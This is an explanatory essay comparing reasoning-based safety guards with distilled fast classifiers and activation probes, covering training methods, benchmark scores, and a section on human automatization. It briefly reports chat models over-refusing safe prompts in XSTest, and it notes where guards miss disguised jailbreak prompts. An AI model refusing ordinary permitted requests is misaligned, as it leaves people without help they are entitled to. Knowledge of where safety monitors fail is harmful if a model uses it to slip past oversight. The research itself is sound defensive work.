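# What is lost when deliberative safety reasoning is distilled into fast classifiers

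## What is being distilled, and why?

Companies that offer AI models to the public often run a second model, called a guard, to judge whether a user's prompt or the main model's response breaks a safety policy. The policy is a set of written rules that say what the guard must flag. Some guards write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. That takes time and computing power, so developers also train fast guards to reach the same verdicts without written reasoning. This training is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs or internal states. Researchers disagree about what the fast guard loses, and the question matters most for cases unlike anything in its training data.

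### Guards, fast classifiers and probes

*GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard as a function that takes a user's prompt and the main model's response and labels each as harmful or unharmful. The paper's own guard, also called GuardReasoner, adds a third label for whether the main model refused. It is a reasoning guard, which means it writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving its verdict. The largest version produces about 260 tokens (words or pieces of words) per query, while a guard that Liu and colleagues trained to give only verdicts produces about 17.

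A fast classifier gives its verdict without writing any reasoning. An early and much-copied example is Meta's Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which is built on a language model with 7 billion parameters. Its first output token is either "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that token also serves as a score. Fast classifiers can also be much smaller. LeanGuard, presented in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026), has 395 million parameters and labels the text in a single pass.

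A probe is smaller still, because it borrows most of its work from another model. When a language model processes a message, each layer of the network turns each token into a long list of numbers, its activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, train small classifiers on the activations from one middle layer of Google's Gemini. The simplest kind averages the activations over the whole message to get a vector x, multiplies x by a learned vector of weights w, adds a constant b and squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1. It flags the message if

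σ(w · x + b) > τ

where σ is the squeezing function and τ is a threshold that the operator picks. Gemini has to compute the activations anyway to answer the user, so the probe adds only this last bit of arithmetic.

### Distillation and its savings

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name. A large model or a group of models, called the teacher, first learns the task. A small model, called the student, then learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs. The student is useful because training can be slow and use a huge amount of computation, but a service with many users has to respond quickly and use much less.

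They also hoped that the student would learn some of how the teacher generalizes. An image classifier gives some probability to every class, and the probabilities it gives to the wrong classes are informative. A picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but it is still far more likely to be mistaken for a garbage truck than for a carrot. In one experiment on handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training examples. The student then missed 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of those errors came from a bias against the missing class. After the researchers corrected this bias by an amount they tuned on the test set, the student got 98.6% of the threes right.

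That result is encouraging for anyone worried about unfamiliar cases, but it may not carry over to guards. A guard with two labels has only one possible wrong answer for each case, so its probabilities contain no ranking of wrong answers for a student model to learn from. They indicate how close a case is to the boundary between the labels, but not the reasons it falls there.

The savings are large because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token needs another pass through the network. Na puts a rough lower bound on the ratio of costs:

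cost of reasoning guard / cost of fast classifier ≳ (T + 1) × (size of reasoning guard / size of fast classifier)

T is the number of reasoning tokens. If the reasoning guard generates a hundred or so tokens and is about three times as large as the classifier, the classifier uses two orders of magnitude less compute. The formula counts each new token as a full pass over the message. Software that stores earlier computation needs less compute than that, but it still has to generate the tokens one after another.

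Guards run much faster when they don't have to write out their reasoning. *HazardAuditor* (2026), which describes a guard for AI agents that operate computers, reports a drop from 3.14 seconds to about 0.3 when a small classifier replaces the written analysis. Other guards keep some of the deliberation as latent reasoning, which is intermediate computation in the model's internal states that never becomes text. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, cut the time from 4.4 seconds to 0.34 with this method, and *RealGuard* (2026) cut it from 0.79 to 0.06. Probes save far more. Kramár and colleagues report that theirs use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of a language model doing the same job, and McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, report about a millionth.

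Whether these savings matter depends on where the guard runs. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) mentions that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute in some of the company's launches. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) is about organisations that must run their guard on ordinary processors and cannot wait several seconds per request. Na considers robots, whose controllers need a verdict within a single control step.

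### Two ways of scoring a guard

The usual score for guards is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of a guard's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful messages that it flags. For example, if 100 of 1,000 messages are harmful and a guard flags 90 of those along with 30 harmless ones, its precision is 90 out of 120, or 75%, and its recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Its F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90), or about 82%.

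The same guard flagged 30 of the 900 harmless messages, a false-positive rate of 3.3%. That may be too many for a service with millions of ordinary users. If the guard produces a score as well as a verdict, the operator can raise the threshold until the guard flags only 1% of harmless messages, here 9. If 60 of the 100 harmful messages still score above the new threshold, the guard's recall at a 1% false-positive rate is 60%. A rival with the same F1 might catch only 15 at that rate, because its mistaken flags score as high as its correct ones.

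*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that written reasoning generally made models more accurate. But at a 1% false-positive rate, a guard built on Meta's Llama 3 caught 40.0% of the harmful cases without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Claims about how much is lost in distillation should therefore specify the score used.

### What distillation can remove

A fast classifier may not write out its reasoning steps as its teacher does, may be a smaller model that holds less knowledge, and may not be given the policy text. The last difference is the easiest to overlook. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and the content to judge, and uses reasoning to apply the policy to the content. OpenAI points out that an ordinary classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It learns from thousands of labelled examples what flagged content tends to have in common, so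 developers have to retrain it when the policy changes.

These losses can occur separately. Llama Guard outputs no reasoning, but it receives the list of forbidden categories with every case. To train it to follow the list, Inan and colleagues took some harmful training examples, deleted the violated categories from the list and changed the label to "safe". *DynaGuard* (2025) describes a guard that follows user-written rules and can run with or without a chain of thought.

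| Guard | Writes reasoning | Reads the policy with each case | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | yes | yes | 20 or 120 billion parameters |
| DynaGuard | optional | yes | 1.7 to 8 billion |
| Llama Guard | no | yes | 7 billion |
| LeanGuard | no | no | 0.4 billion |
| Gemini probe | no | no | tiny, but uses Gemini's activations |

Comparing the top of this table with the bottom changes every factor at once, so if the small guard does worse, the cause might be the missing steps, the missing knowledge, or the missing policy. A loss from one of these changes could also hide a gain from another. Comparing models of equal size doesn't necessarily isolate the effect of reasoning. Liu and colleagues report that GuardReasoner beats Llama Guard 3 by almost 21 points of F1, and both are built on the same 8-billion-parameter model. But they were trained on different data, so the 21 points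 cannot all be attributed to reasoning. Na criticizes earlier work on reasoning guards because its gains "confound the reasoning with architecture, scale, data, and objective".

The remedy is to change one thing and hold the rest constant. Na trains the same base model twice on the same 127,465 examples, once to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and once to write only the verdict. Any gap between those two guards is due to the written reasoning. Na concedes that a more striking comparison, between LeanGuard and a reasoning guard three times its size, does not isolate this effect, because the two also differ in architecture and earlier training.

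*HazardAuditor* comes close to isolating the effect of removing written analysis. The researchers kept the 8-billion-parameter network frozen and attached a small classifier to it, so the guard had the same size and knowledge but gave its verdict without writing an analysis. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, fell from 88% to 70%, and the share of safe cases recognised as safe fell from 88% to 41%. Some of the drop may have another cause, because the researchers hadn't retrained the large network to give quick verdicts.

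### A running example: the home address

Suppose that a policy reads: do not help anyone find where a private person lives. Three requests come in.

The first is a request for the home address of a named woman who is not a public figure. Any set of training examples for this policy would contain hundreds of similar ones, so this is the familiar case.

The second comes with a set of photos that the same woman posted over the holidays, several of them taken from her front step, and asks which street they show. It contains no name and no mention of an address or a home. This is a novel case, because the policy covers it but it differs in kind from the training examples. It is also realistic. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models that read images and found 61% accuracy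 in locating pictures like those on social media. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) tested 13 models on 500 photos, and most of them beat non-experts at working out where the photos were taken. According to the study, selfies taken in private settings can give away a home address.

The third is a question about how to get one's own home address removed from people-search sites. It is harmless but looks a lot like the familiar case.

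A guard that reasons from the policy could take the photo request in steps. The user wants to know the street, and the pictures show the front door of someone who appears to live there, so the answer would reveal where a private person lives. The guard would flag the first two requests and allow the third, since helping people hide their own address doesn't reveal where anyone lives. A classifier that has learned surface features, such as the words "home address" near a request for information, would flag the first and third requests and allow the photo request, getting only the first one right.

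Language models have made mistakes of the second sort. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones and tested chat models on them. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the prompts. It declined to disclose the location of Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, when asked where his office was. GPT-4 did much better overall but refused half of the privacy questions about fictional characters. Röttger and colleagues blame "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words. These are old chat models rather than guards, but a guard can learn the same shortcut from the same sort of data.

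It need not, however, because a classifier built on a large model may have internal states that track what a request is for, and not just how it is worded. A reasoning guard can also reason its way to an error, for instance by taking the word "holidays" to mean that the woman was travelling and the street is not hers. The example also shows why the three removable things need separate tests. To get the photo request right, a guard may need the intermediate steps, the knowledge that a photo can reveal a street, or just the wording of the policy, which forbids finding where someone lives and does not mention addresses.

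Few experiments use cases as carefully chosen as these. Out-of-domain tests, which use a different dataset from the one used in training, are more common, but that dataset may not contain any novel cases. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained only on short prompts did badly on long ones. This is a serious weakness, but a long prompt that asks for a home address is still the familiar case. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to spot high-stakes conversations using text written by GPT-4o, then tested them mostly on real material, including medical records. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. This gap is evidence of how the two compare when the source and style of the text change, but it doesn't show how either would handle a new kind of danger.

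### Where teacher and student part

Measuring what distillation loses requires distinguishing fidelity, which is how well the student matches the teacher's predictions, from generalization, which is how well the student predicts unseen data. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) draws this distinction. In its image experiments, students often made very different predictions from their teachers, even when they had the capacity to match them perfectly. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation in language models between agreement with the teacher and the student's own performance.

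Average scores also don't show whether the student reaches the same verdicts as the teacher. If each is wrong on 10 cases out of 100, they may be wrong on the same 10 and agree on everything, or wrong on a different 10 each and disagree on 20. In the second situation, the student has lost 10 of the teacher's correct verdicts and corrected 10 of its errors. The teacher is not right by definition, and OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons directly from the policy.

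A good test gives the teacher and student guards the same cases, including familiar ones, novel ones and harmless ones that look harmful. People who know the policy then decide which guard is right in each case where the verdicts differ.

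## How is a reasoning guard turned into a fast classifier?

Much of the research on compressing safety reasoning builds on GuardReasoner or uses it as a baseline. A developer who wants a faster guard can train a student model on verdicts alone, or train it with written reasoning and then make it answer without any. The most elaborate method replaces the written steps with latent ones, one at a time. These methods differ in what the student learns from and how much computation it can do before giving its verdict.

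### How GuardReasoner learned to reason

Liu and colleagues started with four public collections of prompts and responses that had labels such as "harmful" and "unharmful" but no explanations. To add them, they gave GPT-4o each prompt, its response and the correct labels, and told it to write out the steps leading to those labels. This produced 127,544 examples with 460,659 reasoning steps, an average of 3.6 per example.

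GuardReasoner is therefore already a student model, trained on reasoning that GPT-4o wrote after being given the verdict. That reasoning justifies a verdict someone else had reached, and it may not resemble how anyone would reach it. When GPT-4o had to judge messages itself, with step-by-step reasoning, its F1 averaged 78.62 out of 100 over GuardReasoner's three tasks. The largest GuardReasoner, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.09. It probably outperformed GPT-4o because its labels came from another source.

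Training had two stages. In the first, the model reads a message x and learns to produce the reasoning r and then the verdict y. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

−log P(r, y | x) = −log P(r | x) − log P(y | x, r)

The right-hand side splits the loss into one term for the reasoning and one for the verdict given that reasoning. The model is therefore trained to give a verdict only when the reasoning is present. It may never learn to go straight from the message to the verdict, which is a problem if the reasoning is later removed.

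The second stage is preference training on hard cases. Liu and colleagues sampled several outputs from the guard for each example and kept the examples it got right only some of the time. To find more of these, they also sampled from three other guards trained on different parts of the data. Each hard case provides a correct and an incorrect output, both with their reasoning, and training makes the correct one more probable relative to the incorrect one. Cases the guard mostly got wrong receive up to 1.2 times the normal weight, and cases it mostly got right receive as little as 0.8 times. This stage raised the average F1 of the largest version from 83.34 to 84.04, so the guard had already reached nearly all of its final performance after the first stage.

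Liu and colleagues also trained a guard of the same size on the same four collections with labels only, and it averaged 67.48. That score may make the written reasoning look more necessary than it is, because a guard trained with labels from just one of the collections averaged 78.89. Adding data should not lower the average by 11 points, and most of the drop was in refusal detection, so something probably went wrong in the mixed training. At 1 billion parameters, the mixed label-only guard averaged 74.71, whereas Na got 81.42 from a label-only guard with the same base model.

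Wrong labels in the benchmarks also make small differences between guards hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues took cases that GuardReasoner had apparently got wrong and asked three people to relabel them with the guard's explanation in view. The guard's average F1 rose from 84.09 to 90.98. That may overstate the number of wrong labels, because the annotators saw the guard's explanation but no argument for the original label. Still, a gap of a point or less between two guards could easily come from wrong labels.

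### Training on verdicts alone

The simplest way to make a fast classifier is to throw the reasoning away. The student sees a message, its true label and the teacher's probability that the message is harmful. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024), in *HarmAug*, use the standard loss for this:

loss = (1 − λ) · KL(p ‖ q) + λ · BCE(c, q)

Here p is the teacher's probability that the message is harmful, q is the student's, and c is the true label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

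KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

It is zero when the two agree. The second term, binary cross-entropy, penalizes the student for giving a low probability to the true label:

BCE(c, q) = −c log q − (1 − c) log(1 − q)

The weight λ sets the balance between them, and Lee and colleagues use 0.5.

With only two labels, this loss has a simple meaning. Apart from a constant that the student can't affect, it is the same as training the student toward a single target:

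t = (1 − λ)p + λc

Suppose the teacher gives the photo request from the home-address example a 0.7 probability of being harmful, and the true label is "harmful". With λ at 0.5, the student's target is 0.85. If the label were "harmless", the target would be 0.35. This number is all the student gets from the teacher about the case. If the teacher's reasoning identified someone's front door in the photos, the student has to learn to detect that from many such numbers, or use some other feature that predicts them.

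Lee and colleagues got the best results when they trained the student on the teacher's probabilities rounded to 0 or 1, which removes any sign of how close each case was. This fits the earlier point that a two-label teacher's probabilities contain little extra information.

The teacher in *HarmAug* is Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters and writes no reasoning. The student, a version of the language model DeBERTa, has 435 million parameters, about a twentieth as many, and costs about a quarter as much to run. The experiment therefore shows the effect of making a guard smaller, but not the effect of removing written reasoning.

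A small student can easily overfit its training data, and the harmful instructions in the existing data were not very varied. So Lee and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 more. They paired each one with a refusal, a harmful response and an empty response, and the teacher labelled all the pairs. A clustering program found 65 groups of prompts in the original data and 332 after the addition. Average F1 over four benchmarks rose only slightly, from 72.74 to 73.57. The area under the precision-recall curve, which covers every possible threshold, rose more, from 79.62 to 83.62. The new examples therefore improved the student's ranking of messages by harmfulness more than its verdicts at one threshold.

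The student's average F1 is higher than the teacher's, which is 70.80. But the average combines two wins and two losses:

| Benchmark | Teacher (8 billion) | Student (435 million) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 80.61 | 72.36 |
| HarmBench | 85.51 | 83.31 |
| ToxicChat | 48.59 | 62.83 |
| WildGuardMix | 68.52 | 75.76 |

The student had trained on other examples from WildGuardMix, with their true labels, so its win on that benchmark is unsurprising. It lost 8 points on OpenAI Moderation. This student is better described as a different guard than as a compressed copy of its teacher.

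Lee and colleagues also trained smaller versions of DeBERTa on the same data with the same teacher. F1 fell to 70.93 at 184 million parameters, 67.82 at 142 million and 64.42 at 71 million. None of the models writes reasoning and all were trained on the same examples, so the 9-point drop from the original, larger model to the smallest is a fairly clean measure of the effect of size. Besides being less expensive to run, a small guard is quick to retrain. Neither the teacher nor the student could initially recognise harmful requests written in ASCII codes. After brief further training on 25 encoded request-and-response pairs, mixed with ordinary examples, the student detected most of them, while the teacher still had difficulty.

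### Reasoning in training, none in use

A developer can also keep the written reasoning as teaching material. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, describe a guard with 4 billion parameters that learns from written reasoning but does not write any in use. (They are a different group from the one that made GuardReasoner.)

GLM-5.1, a large language model, annotated 1.9 million examples in a fixed order. For each one, it wrote out its reasoning, then labelled the intent (normal, risky or attack), the category of risk, and finally the safety level (safe, unsafe or borderline). The order matters because the same sensitive topic can come up for good and bad purposes. For example, a question about removing one's own home address from people-search sites has a normal intent. A guard that has already labelled the intent as normal should be less likely to flag the question just because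 it mentions a home address.

When GLM-5.1's safety label contradicted the label an example came with, the model labeled the example three more times. If the three runs agreed on a new label, experts checked it. If the runs split, the example was labeled borderline. After filtering and balancing, the researchers had 811,897 examples, of which 44,763 were borderline.

The researchers first trained the guard on examples in two formats. All the borderline examples and half of the others included written reasoning, and the rest had only the three labels. The researchers then ran the guard three times on its training examples to find the ones that were still hard. They set aside the examples it got right every time. The ones it got wrong every time went into another round of supervised training with written reasoning, because preference training needs a correct output and the guard had produced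 none. When only some runs were right, the outputs became pairs for preference training, much as in GuardReasoner.

In use, DT-Guard writes only the intent, the category and the safety level, in that order, so the first two can inform its verdict. For the photo request, it could label the intent as risky and pick a category that covers privacy before choosing between "safe" and "unsafe". This gives it far less to work from than a chain of thought would, but more than Llama Guard has when it produces its verdict as the first token.

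DT-Guard's F1 averages 88.6 on ten sets of prompts and 87.0 on seven sets of responses, or 87.8 overall. The best competing guard in the comparison, Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters, gets 85.8. To find out which parts of the training were responsible, Liu, Miao and colleagues trained several variants from the same base model. None of them writes reasoning when tested.

| Training | Average F1 |
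|---|---|
| No intent labels, no written reasoning | 85.1 |
| Intent labels, no written reasoning | 85.6 |
| Intent labels, written reasoning on every example | 82.8 |
| Intent labels, written reasoning on half the examples | 84.0 |
| Intent labels, written reasoning on all borderline examples and half the rest | 86.0 |
| The same, plus supervised training on persistent failures | 86.4 |
| The same, plus preference training on unstable cases | 87.8 |

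Adding reasoning to every training example made the guard worse than adding none. Liu, Miao and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training and use, because the guard had learned to depend on text that it was then prevented from generating. GuardReasoner's loss formula suggests it would have the same problem. Adding reasoning mainly to borderline cases helped by only 0.4 points over labels alone.

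The biggest single gain, 1.4 points, came from the preference training. The training pairs contained written reasoning, which may have contributed, but extra practice on unstable cases might have helped just as much with labels alone. The experiments don't separate these explanations. DT-Guard is evidence that a guard can score well without writing out its reasoning in use. But it doesn't report a score for the finished guard with reasoning switched back on, so we can't tell how much performance is lost by leaving the reasoning out.

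### Replacing written steps with latent ones

Sai and colleagues trained their guard, CoLaGuard, to reason without writing out its steps. Its 8-billion-parameter version has the same base model as GuardReasoner and uses the same training examples, without the refusal task. It first learns to write out its reasoning in full. Training then gradually replaces the written steps with latent ones, starting with the first. Sai and colleagues borrowed this schedule from work on mathematics and logic, where replacing too much text at once can make training unstable.

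In a latent step, a language model makes another pass through its layers without writing a token. Normally, each pass ends with a vector called the hidden state, which the model uses to choose a token, and that token becomes input to the next pass. The token holds only a small part of what the hidden state contained. In a latent step, the model skips the choice and feeds the hidden state itself into the next pass.

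For a training example with three written steps, the schedule looks like this:

| Stage | What comes between the message and the verdict |
|---|---|
| 0 | written steps 1, 2 and 3 |
| 1 | one latent step, then written steps 2 and 3 |
| 2 | two latent steps, then written step 3 |
| 3 | three latent steps |
| 4 to 6 | four, five and then six latent steps |
| Final | six latent steps |

Sai and colleagues stopped at six because about 80% of the examples have no more than six written steps. Longer examples still have text left after stage 6, which the final stage deletes.

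The loss covers only the remaining text and the verdict, so there is no target for what a latent step should contain. In stage 1, the first latent step is useful if it helps the model write steps 2 and 3 and reach the right verdict. By the final stage, the verdict is the only training signal. If the first written step for some request was "the user wants to know where this person lives", the latent step that replaces it doesn't have to represent that thought and could instead hold a rough guess at the verdict.

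Feeding a hidden state back in has a drawback. The model has learned to read token embeddings, which are the vectors that stand for tokens at its input, and a hidden state may look quite unlike any of them. CoLaGuard deals with this by using a formula from *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026):

input = α · h + (1 − α) · e

The vector h is the hidden state, and e is an average of the embeddings of the likely next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives "street" a probability of 0.6 and "house" a probability of 0.4, then e is 0.6 times the embedding of "street" plus 0.4 times that of "house". Early in latent training, α falls from 1, where the input is just the hidden state, to 0.6.

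Mixing h with e should help because it moves the input closer to those the model usually receives. Let M be the set of all weighted averages of token embeddings, which is roughly the region where those usual inputs lie. Because e always lies in M, the mixture's distance from M is at most α times the distance from h to M. With α at 0.6, mixing reduces the distance by at least 40%. In the larger version of CoLaGuard, a small trained network then adjusts the result further.

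Other latent guards use different designs. *RealGuard* replaces the written reasoning one task at a time and lets the guard determine when to stop its latent steps. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) processes all the latent positions in a single pass. *LPG* (2026) compresses reasoning about user-supplied policies.

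CoLaGuard's main result is that it matches GuardReasoner's F1 while using far less time and far fewer tokens. Sai and colleagues tested both on five sets of prompts and five sets of responses. The unweighted average F1 over the ten sets is 83.78 for CoLaGuard and 83.77 for GuardReasoner. CoLaGuard takes 342 milliseconds and 13 tokens per query, compared with 4,408 milliseconds and 289 tokens for GuardReasoner.

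The time saved in practice depends a lot on the set-up. *RealGuard* measured GuardReasoner at 792 milliseconds and CoLaGuard at 59 when processing eight messages at a time, again a ratio of about 13. Liu and colleagues, using software designed to serve many requests at once, measured GuardReasoner at only 36 milliseconds per query and a guard of the same size that doesn't reason at 14, a ratio of about 2.6. The 36 milliseconds are probably an average over requests running side by side, so a single user would wait longer. But for a company that cares mostly about its total computing bill, the saving may be closer to a factor of 2.6 than 13.

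### What CoLaGuard's results establish

CoLaGuard and GuardReasoner tie on average, but their F1 scores differ on individual benchmarks. On ToxicChat, which consists of messages from real users, CoLaGuard scores 75.26 and GuardReasoner scores 78.79. On the responses in the WildGuard test set, CoLaGuard scores 81.23 and GuardReasoner scores 78.20. Sai and colleagues don't report how often the two guards gave the same verdict on the same message, so we don't know how many correct verdicts were lost and how many were gained.

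They also describe the baseline as GuardReasoner without preference training, but the scores in their tables are the ones Liu and colleagues published for the full version. In one way this makes the tie more impressive, since CoLaGuard had no preference training. But it means the two guards differ in preference training as well as in whether their reasoning is written or latent. CoLaGuard's own stage 0, before any of its reasoning became latent, would be a closer comparison, but there is no score for it.

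Do the latent steps do any real work? Sai and colleagues tested this by taking the finished guard and cutting its latent steps short:

| Latent steps allowed | Combined F1 | Milliseconds per query |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.92 | 236 |
| 2 | 82.31 | 256 |
| 4 | 82.43 | 294 |
| 6 | 83.78 | 342 |

CoLaGuard concludes that each latent step contributes to the verdict. The finished guard clearly depends on these steps, but this doesn't show that a guard needs them, because CoLaGuard was never trained to give a verdict directly from the message. In DT-Guard, a guard trained with reasoning on every example and tested without it scored 2.8 points below one trained on labels alone. CoLaGuard's drop at zero steps is 2.9 points. The two figures come from different models and tests, so the close match is partly luck, but DT-Guard's result shows that a mismatch between training and use can cause a drop of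 this size on its own.

Sai and colleagues also averaged the hidden states for harmful and harmless cases at each latent step. In CoLaGuard, the two averages start close together and move apart over the steps. In a version without the fusion formula, which has a combined F1 of 81.82, they are already apart at the first step and change little afterwards. This pattern is what one would expect if CoLaGuard refined its judgement along the way. But it is only a correlation, and Sai and colleagues acknowledge that they would need more causal tests to establish what each step contributes.

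The comparison with Llama Guard 3 is less informative. Sai and colleagues give it a combined F1 of 75.55 and treat the 8-point gap as the advantage of reasoning-based guards over a classifier that doesn't reason. But CoLaGuard, like GuardReasoner, also differs from Llama Guard 3 in its training data. The benchmarks include test sets from the same four collections that supplied CoLaGuard's training examples, which gives CoLaGuard an advantage unrelated to reasoning. The 75.55 also seems to reflect a copying error, because two of Llama Guard 3's scores for prompts match figures from other columns in the tables of Liu and colleagues. With the right figures, the average would be about 73.5.

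CoLaGuard lacks a control guard with the same base model and examples, trained from the start to give only verdicts. *RealGuard* comes closer to providing one. It trains GuardReasoner further in several ways with matched settings. The table gives the average F1 over three tasks.

| Further training | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 81.50 | 82.98 | 82.95 |
| Written reasoning | 82.04 | 82.78 | 83.61 |
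| Latent steps from the start | 82.18 | 84.03 | 83.97 |
| Latent steps introduced gradually | 82.69 | 84.41 | 85.02 |

The gradual latent version beats the verdict-only version at every size, by 1.2 to 2.1 points. This is better evidence that latent steps help than CoLaGuard's truncation test, because the verdict-only guards were trained for the way they were tested. Introducing the latent steps all at once gave about half to three-quarters of the advantage, depending on the size, and the gradual schedule added the rest.

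These results are tentative because each score comes from a single run and all the guards began as GuardReasoner, which had learned to reason in writing. A guard trained out of written reasoning may do worse than one that never learned it. The latent guard also does little extra computation. At 8 billion parameters, it averages 1.6 latent steps per message and is no slower than the verdict-only guard. One or two extra passes can help, but they are probably too few for anything like the three or four written steps they replaced.

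CoLaGuard had matched GuardReasoner, its written counterpart, to within a hundredth of a point on average. *RealGuard* also retested CoLaGuard on prompts that attackers had disguised to get past safety filters. On disguised prompts from WildGuard and ToxicChat, CoLaGuard did as well as GuardReasoner or slightly better. But on 2,210 examples from WildJailbreak, its F1 was 88.47, about 8 points below GuardReasoner's 96.60. RealGuard's own latent guard scored 95.65 on the same examples, so latent reasoning doesn't have to cause a drop that large.

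## What happens to people when deliberate judgement becomes automatic?

People also learn to skip deliberate steps. A learner driver thinks about every gear change, while an experienced driver can change gear while talking. Psychologists call this automatization: with practice, a task comes to need little attention or deliberate thought. It makes people faster and usually more accurate, but it has drawbacks. Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, gives the example of someone driving a visiting scholar to dinner who gets so deep in conversation that they may drive to the office instead.

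To measure such losses, some psychologists have trained people on one simple task for hundreds or thousands of trials and then changed it. Others have let people use a method successfully a few times and then given them a problem that needs a different one. In both kinds of experiment, people tend to stick with what they practised. But a few successes with a method don't make it automatic, so it matters whether the practice removed deliberate thinking.

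### Learning to spot letters, then unlearning it

Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, distinguish controlled from automatic processing. Controlled processing is slow and takes attention, but people can easily change it. Automatic processing takes little attention and can handle several things at once, but it is hard to change or suppress once learned.

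In one of Shiffrin and Schneider's experiments, four people saw four target consonants before each trial, then looked for them in a rapid series of 20 displays. Each display showed two consonants for a fifth of a second. On half of the trials, one display contained one of the targets. For two participants, the targets always came from the first half of the alphabet and the other letters, called distractors, from the second half. For the other two, the halves were swapped. A target on one trial was therefore never a distractor on another, which the researchers call consistent mapping.

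At first, the participants caught just over half of the targets. After about 900 trials they caught about 90%, and over the first 1,500 trials their false alarms fell from about 12% to 3%. They said they repeated the four letters to themselves for the first 600 trials or so, then gradually stopped and only glanced at the letters before starting. Shiffrin and Schneider then cut the time per display to 120 milliseconds, and after another 600 trials the participants caught about 82% of the targets. The researchers estimated that someone searching deliberately would have needed 600 to 800 milliseconds per display to do as well.

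The researchers then swapped the two sets of letters, so that every old target became a distractor, and went back to the slower displays. The participants knew about the swap but still did much worse than they had as complete beginners. They needed about 2,100 trials to get back to 90%, more than twice as many as they had needed to learn the task originally.

The participants could still search deliberately, and they reported going back to repeating the letters to themselves. Unlike beginners, though, they had spent 2,100 trials learning to notice letters that they now had to ignore, and this interfered with their search. Another experiment in the same paper confirmed that such letters disrupt a deliberate search when they appear as distractors.

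A study of four people searching for letters is weak evidence about judgement in general. The swap is also about the harshest change possible, because it makes every learned response wrong. Most unfamiliar cases don't reverse what people have learned. If the participants had switched to symbols they had never practised with, they would have lost the benefit of their practice, but they wouldn't have had to overcome it.

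Practice does not make every task automatic. In earlier experiments, Shiffrin and Schneider used the same letters as targets on some trials and distractors on others. People had to keep searching deliberately, and their success depended strongly on how many letters they were looking for and how many were on display. With consistent mapping, where targets were never distractors, those numbers made almost no difference. Schneider also concludes in *Automatic/Controlled Processing Concepts and Their Implications for the Training of Skills* that performance improves with consistent correct practice. Varied practice is therefore limited, because people stay flexible but slow when the right response to a letter keeps changing.

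### Remembered answers and compiled rules

Whether a practised skill extends to new cases depends on what people learn from practice. Logan's theory is that they remember individual cases. Children, for example, first add small numbers by counting, which takes effort but works for any pair. After enough practice, they remember that 4 + 3 is 7 and no longer count.

In Logan's theory, a person starts with a general method that is slow but sufficient for the task. Each time the person attends to a case, memory stores a separate record of the case and the response. When the same case comes up again, the person starts working out the answer by the general method, and at the same time attention to the case brings back the stored records. Whichever process finishes first supplies the response. Logan counts a performance as automatic when it comes from memory.

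Practice adds records, which makes it more likely that at least one will be retrieved quickly. Suppose the time to retrieve each record varies independently, with an exponential distribution and a mean of m. The chance that one record takes longer than time t is e^(−t/m), so the chance that all N take longer is that number raised to the power N, or e^(−Nt/m). The fastest record therefore takes m/N on average. With ten records, the average wait for the fastest would be a tenth of the wait with one, even though no single record had become faster to retrieve.

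Other distributions give a slower improvement, but Logan proves that the general shape holds for a broad class of them. It is known as the power law of practice:

RT = a + b × N⁻ᶜ

RT is the response time after N presentations, a is the limit that practice can't improve on, b is the most time that practice can save, and c is the rate of learning. In one experiment, people decided whether strings of four letters were English words, and saw some strings 16 times. In the best-fitting curve for the repeated words, a is 485 milliseconds, b is 101 milliseconds and c is 0.749. The curve gives response times of 586 milliseconds for the first presentation, 545 for the second, 506 for the eighth and 498 for the sixteenth. The first repetition saves 41 milliseconds, and the last eight together save about 9. People became only slightly faster at judging new strings over the same period, so most of what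 they had learned was about particular strings.

Many theories predict the power law for average times. Logan's also predicts that response times become less variable with practice, and that their standard deviation falls with the same exponent c as the average. In the exponential example, the mean and standard deviation of the fastest retrieval time are both m/N. The data from the word task fit this prediction well.

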